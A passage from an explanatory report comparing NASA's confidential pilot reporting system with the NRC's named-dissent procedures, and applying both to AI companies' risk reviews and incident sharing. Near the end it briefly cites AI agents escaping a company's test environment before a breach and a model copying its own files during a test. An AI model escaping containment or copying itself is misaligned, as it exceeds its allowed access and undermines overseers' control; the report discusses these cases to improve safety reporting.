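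*Scalable Delphi* (2026) examines whether language models could replace the human panel. It cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but were too positive. A language model has no promotion at stake, so its estimates could be a useful comparison when staff seem to report suspiciously little concern. But it can't report the doubts a tester had and never wrote down, which a private first round is meant to collect.

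These projects study AI risk in general. None is a company's review of its own model that excluded its executives, so they can't show whether excluding executives would change the estimates. A company may have run such a review without publishing it. Anthropic's 2026 staff survey collected individual judgments, but the company knew who gave them and followed up with only some of the respondents.

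A launch review wouldn't need 50 estimates from each person. Ten reviewers answering three questions in two rounds would produce 60 estimates and could probably finish within a few days. The company could also measure anchoring directly. After the private first round, it would randomly split the reviewers into two groups, sending one the usual summary and the other the same summary with an executive's estimate added. It would keep the groups apart until everyone had answered again. If the second group moved further toward the executive's number than the first, that would suggest anchoring, though the company would have to pool many reviews to measure it.

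## Confidential aviation reports and named dissent at the US nuclear regulator

An organizer chooses the members of a Delphi panel and tells them what to estimate. But the person who notices a danger is often someone nobody thought to ask, so aviation and nuclear power have permanent channels for such people to raise concerns. American pilots report to NASA, which removes their names before passing anything on. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US reactors, usually object under their own names and get a written answer.

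### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

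The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting program the following May. But the FAA could also fine pilots and suspend their licenses. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the agency's admission that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976.

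### One report from start to finish

Suppose a pilot taxiing at Los Angeles in heavy rain mistakes a closed strip of pavement for a taxiway, stops in time, and sends NASA a report online or by post. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, recruited from experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, screen the report within five working days. If they see a hazard, they can alert an organization able to fix it, without naming the pilot. They also combine the report with any others about the same event.

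An analyst may then phone the pilot, which is possible only because the report is confidential rather than anonymous. If the pilot wrote "I missed the marking", the analyst can ask whether rain had hidden it or the pilot was looking at a chart. New paint would help with the first problem, and a change in cockpit routine would help with the second.

After the analysis, NASA returns the part of the form with the pilot's name, destroys the original report, and may add a version without identifying details to a public database. NASA can't be forced to reveal a name it no longer has, though this also prevents anyone from calling the pilot with further questions.

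The returned strip proves that the pilot filed a report. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. Under an earlier edition of the rules, the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, NASA forwarded reports of crimes and accidents without removing the reporter's identity.

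The Los Angeles example is invented, but NASA did send an alert about taxiway markings there in 2023. The airport replied that the markings met official standards but could be hard to see in bad weather, and that it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway. A channel that accepted only reports of broken rules would have missed this hazard. But NASA can't order such changes and depends on the recipients of its alerts to act.

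### Why a count of reports says little

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, fewer than usual, and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports.

The number of reports depends heavily on how much people fly. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Figures from NASA (2008) also show a fall after the attacks of September 2001. These falls do not show that pilots had become less candid or that each flight had become safer.

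The number of reports also depends on how many people witness each incident. In an invented example, an AI company receives six reports in a quarter, and each employee who sees an incident has a 30% chance of reporting it. At least three situations would produce six reports on average.

| Incidents | Witnesses to each | Expected reports | Chance that someone reports a given incident | Incidents nobody reports |
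|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 6 | 30% | 14 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 51% | About 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 76% | About 1 |

The company might be missing one incident or fourteen, even though its staff are equally candid in every row. It can narrow the range by matching reports to events, as NASA does, and by comparing the reports with records that don't depend on anyone's willingness to speak, such as computer logs.

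The people who report are also self-selected. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 53% of the reports in February 2026, while mechanics and air traffic controllers sent about 3% each. Mechanics hold FAA certificates too, so the waiver alone can't explain the difference. Pilots may run into more incidents, or have more colleagues who file. The waiver probably affects which incidents pilots report, because a pilot who expects the FAA to find out has a much stronger reason to file within ten days than one who thinks nobody noticed.

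### Objecting by name at the NRC

The NRC has separate procedures for dissent on drafts and on settled positions. Under the NRC's (2020) rules, an employee who wrote, contributed to or reviewed a draft can formally refuse to concur with it. The employee gives reasons on a form, the supervisor can add comments, and managers record their evaluation on the same form. The agency must complete the required steps before issuing the document, and supervisors may not blame the employee for the delay.

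An employee who disagrees but wants less attention can ask to be taken off the list of people signing the document. This isn't a formal objection, but the supervisor must still tell the others about the disagreement, so the person signing the document should know why the name was removed.

Once the agency has settled its position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion. According to the NRC (2023), a panel of normally three members reviews it, and none of them should have authority over the employee. If the employee submits a list of suggested members, one panelist comes from that list. Before the review begins, the panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks the employee to agree to it. That step would have helped the Columbia engineers, whose doubts sounded weaker each time someone else summarized them.

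The panel may not consider the employee's qualifications or motives. It advises a senior manager, who makes the decision and has to explain it to the employee. The employee can then appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to the commissioners who head the NRC. Contractors can file an opinion but can't appeal.

Employees can withhold their names by giving an unsigned opinion to a manager who agrees to act as a surrogate and relay questions and answers. This allows follow-up questions, much as a NASA analyst can phone a pilot. The procedure excludes fully anonymous opinions, and the NRC warns that it may not always be able to protect the employee's identity, partly because the public can request agency records.

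Both procedures still bring the employee face to face with senior people. The rules expect employees to talk to their managers before filing, unless something prevents it. After they file, the program manager may try "rapid resolution", which commonly means a meeting between the employee and the decision-maker, sometimes with agency lawyers or the director of enforcement present. If they agree on a way forward and the employee withdraws the objection, the case closes. This can save months of work when the disagreement is a misunderstanding. But an employee who chose a written procedure to avoid arguing with a superior may still end up arguing with one.

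### The 2018 reprisal study

The rules forbid reprisal, and in 2018 the NRC's Office of Enforcement examined whether staff trusted them. The study, which the agency released with redactions in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), drew on staff surveys, earlier audits and a focus group. The table gives the main survey results. About 76% of staff responded to the 2017 survey, and 2,403 people answered the question about raising concerns.

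| Statement | Agreed | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up at the NRC | 77% (2015) | 45% (1998) |
| Truth can go up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 64% (2015) | 37% (2002) |
| Management actively tries to detect and prevent retaliation | 49% (2015) | 57% (2012) |
| I can raise concerns or different opinions without fear of negative consequences | 69% (2017) | 65% (2016) |

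The long-term improvement is large, but the results in the first two rows had not changed significantly since 2009. About a third of staff thought that using the dissent procedures would harm a career, and about half didn't know. Roughly 15% said they would not be willing to use the procedures, and 82% of those, or about one in eight of all employees, gave fear of the consequences as a reason.

In the 2015 survey, 20% of staff had heard of someone who received a negative reaction within the past year after raising a differing view. That is about 600 of the agency's roughly 3,000 employees. They may have heard about hundreds of different cases or the same one, and either could discourage people from objecting.

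Evidence of actual reprisal is weaker. The agency's inspector general found in 2010 that several employees had received lower performance ratings right after refusing to concur, but couldn't establish that their refusal was the cause. The Office of Enforcement counted about five reports of reprisal over three years. It had asked other offices for totals without names rather than confidential records, so it couldn't check whether two offices had counted the same complaint.

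More than five people probably felt punished. The study cites research on workplace harassment in which about three in four of those affected never talked to a supervisor, manager or union representative about it. Harassment differs from a technical dispute, but in both cases the person may have to complain to the managers responsible.

The Office of Enforcement also surveyed people who had used the procedures, and many believed it had brought them negative consequences. The NRC redacted the figures, arguing that so few people had taken part that the numbers might identify them. Someone leaked the results for differing professional opinions to Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and he published them in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018). The percentages suggested that nine people had answered the 2013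 survey. In 2016 every result was either 0% or 100%, so there may have been only one respondent, who reported a negative consequence.

Lochbaum argued that the redactions were unjustified because the page named nobody. But when every respondent gives the same answer, anyone who finds out who took part also knows what they said. The NRC publishes some dissenters' opinions, so colleagues could narrow down who the respondents were. The NRC's worry about identifying them was reasonable, although it also had an interest in keeping embarrassing figures private.

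The two sides also disagreed about what the surveys meant. The study concluded that the data did not conclusively show widespread reprisal or a "chilled work environment", the NRC's term for a workplace where fear of raising concerns extends beyond an isolated case. Lochbaum thought the data plainly did. The NRC's own practice supports him to some extent, because it has historically treated a nuclear plant as potentially needing attention when 20% or more of its workers fear retaliation, and the study put the comparable figure for the NRC's own staff at about 20%. The NRC still applies the concept to others, and announced that it had sent the nuclear company Holtec a letter after an inspection found a chilled work environment (NRC, 2026).

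None of this shows how often fear changed an NRC decision. People who said they were afraid may have objected anyway, and others may have stayed quiet because they were busy or thought objecting was pointless. The surveys didn't compare employees' private technical opinions with what they said in meetings.

### Faster answers since March 2026

*NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, a March 2026 article in Nuclear News, reports that staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or fewer, although the agency makes thousands of decisions. It also reports that objections to drafts historically took 59 business days. The goal for differing professional opinions was 135 business days, more than six months, and the agency didn't always meet it. The new targets are 11 to 15 days for drafts and 11 to 21 for settled positions.

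The NRC plans to save time by assigning staff to work only on the dissent, refusing to reopen questions it has already answered, and ranking each objection by its importance for safety. In two trials on drafts, the process took an average of 7.5 days. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had recommended faster decisions and responses scaled to an issue's importance for safety.

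A quick answer can make objecting seem less futile, especially if it arrives while managers can still change the decision. But ranking an objection before investigating it favors people who already have good evidence. An engineer's vague suspicion about a serious hazard may get a low ranking because nobody has done the analysis that would show how serious the hazard is.

The reforms come as the NRC is rewriting many of its safety rules. In a letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked for every formal dissent on the changes, along with management's responses. A written record lets Congress see objections that managers rejected. An employee who objects may also have to consider how politicians will read the form, as members of the Federal Reserve's committee had to consider future readers after 1993.

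### Protection or an answer

| | Aviation reports | Dissent at the NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Incidents and hazards, including the reporter's own mistakes | Disagreement with a draft or a settled position |
| Who knows the name | NASA, until it finishes its analysis | Usually everyone involved, though a surrogate can sometimes conceal it |
| Number | About 10,000 a month | About ten a year or fewer |
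| What the person gets | Proof of filing and possible protection from an FAA penalty | A response to the objection, with reasons |
| Main weakness | Nobody has to act on the report | The objector may suffer for it |

In a year, NASA receives roughly 12,000 reports for every dissent at the NRC, but this doesn't prove that confidentiality makes people that much more willing to speak up. Far more people work in aviation than at the NRC, and a pilot can describe a confusing sign in a few minutes. Someone filing a differing professional opinion has to document the agency's position, explain what is wrong with it and propose an alternative. A pilot's report may also bring a personal benefit, while a dissent rarely does.

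NASA's system mainly reduces people's fear of speaking up, while the NRC's mainly addresses their sense that it is pointless. A pilot may never learn whether a report changed anything, but an NRC employee learns what the agency decided and why. Anyone who later reads the file can judge whether the reasons were good. Because objectors are named, they can also explain the problem in person and show that they have relevant knowledge, although the panel isn't supposed to give weight to credentials.

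Both systems let someone ask follow-up questions without revealing the reporter's identity to everyone, but reporters have less reason to trust the NRC's surrogate than NASA's analysts. The surrogate is a manager in the same agency, while NASA doesn't employ or regulate the pilots who file reports.

### Using the two designs at AI companies

The aviation system would suit incidents that other AI companies could learn from. If a model escapes from one company's test environment, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face breach, its rivals may have made the same mistake in setting up theirs. If the company kept the lesson to itself, it would repeat what happened before the TWA crash.

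NASA runs a similar system for railroads, and people in US health care, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity have adapted its design to develop their own. NASA (2021) has presented the aviation model to a cybersecurity audience. Cybersecurity incidents can also involve secrets that would help an attacker.

An AI version would need an organization to collect reports that neither employs the people reporting nor punishes their companies. California's attorney general can receive reports under SB 53 but also enforces that law, and so would be in much the same position as the FAA in 1975. A separate public body or a nonprofit with legal protection for its records could more easily win staff's trust.

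Hiding a reporter's identity would be much harder in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might report a confusing taxiway, but only a handful of people may have seen a particular model copy its own files during a test. Removing the company's name would hide the reporter from the public and perhaps from rivals, but the reporter's managers would still recognize the incident and know who was working that day. The organization collecting the reports could make reporters harder to identify by waiting several months and combining similar reports from different companies, but then an urgent warning would arrive too late.

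The FAA's waiver has no obvious equivalent either. The FAA can promise not to suspend a license because it controls the license, but an AI regulator doesn't control whether a vice-president recommends someone for promotion. Companies could make a narrower promise not to discipline an employee for an inadvertent policy breach that the employee reports within ten days. Jasmine Wang says she told an OpenAI executive within minutes that she had accidentally opened a sensitive email. If her account is right, such a rule would have protected her from discipline for opening it.

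Trade secrets are another problem. The warning that could have saved Flight 514 needed only a location and an altitude. A useful warning about an escaped model might have to describe the company's security system, the model's abilities and how it escaped. The collector could publish a general description and send the technical details only to security staff at companies that need them, under an agreement not to use them for anything else. Staff who file reports would also need clear permission to share such details with the collector, since a vague rule could expose them to accusations of leaking.

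If a draft puts a risk at 5% and one tester thinks it is 15%, the NRC's procedure for drafts fits the dispute better than confidential incident reporting does. There is no incident to share, and hiding names would help little because colleagues probably already know who disagrees. Under the NRC's procedure, anyone who wrote or reviewed the risk report could refuse to concur, agree on a summary of the objection, and receive a written answer before the company released the model. The NRC's new target of 11 to 15 business days would fit many launch schedules if the company circulated its draft early enough.

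At the NRC's rate of about ten formal objections a year among roughly 3,000 employees, a company with 200 safety staff would receive one every year and a half on average, and none in about half of all years. It therefore couldn't tell from a year without objections whether its staff agreed with management, had settled their disagreements informally or were afraid to object. It could learn more by asking each reviewer for a private estimate before circulating the draft, then checking whether those who disagreed with the conclusion had filed a formal objection.
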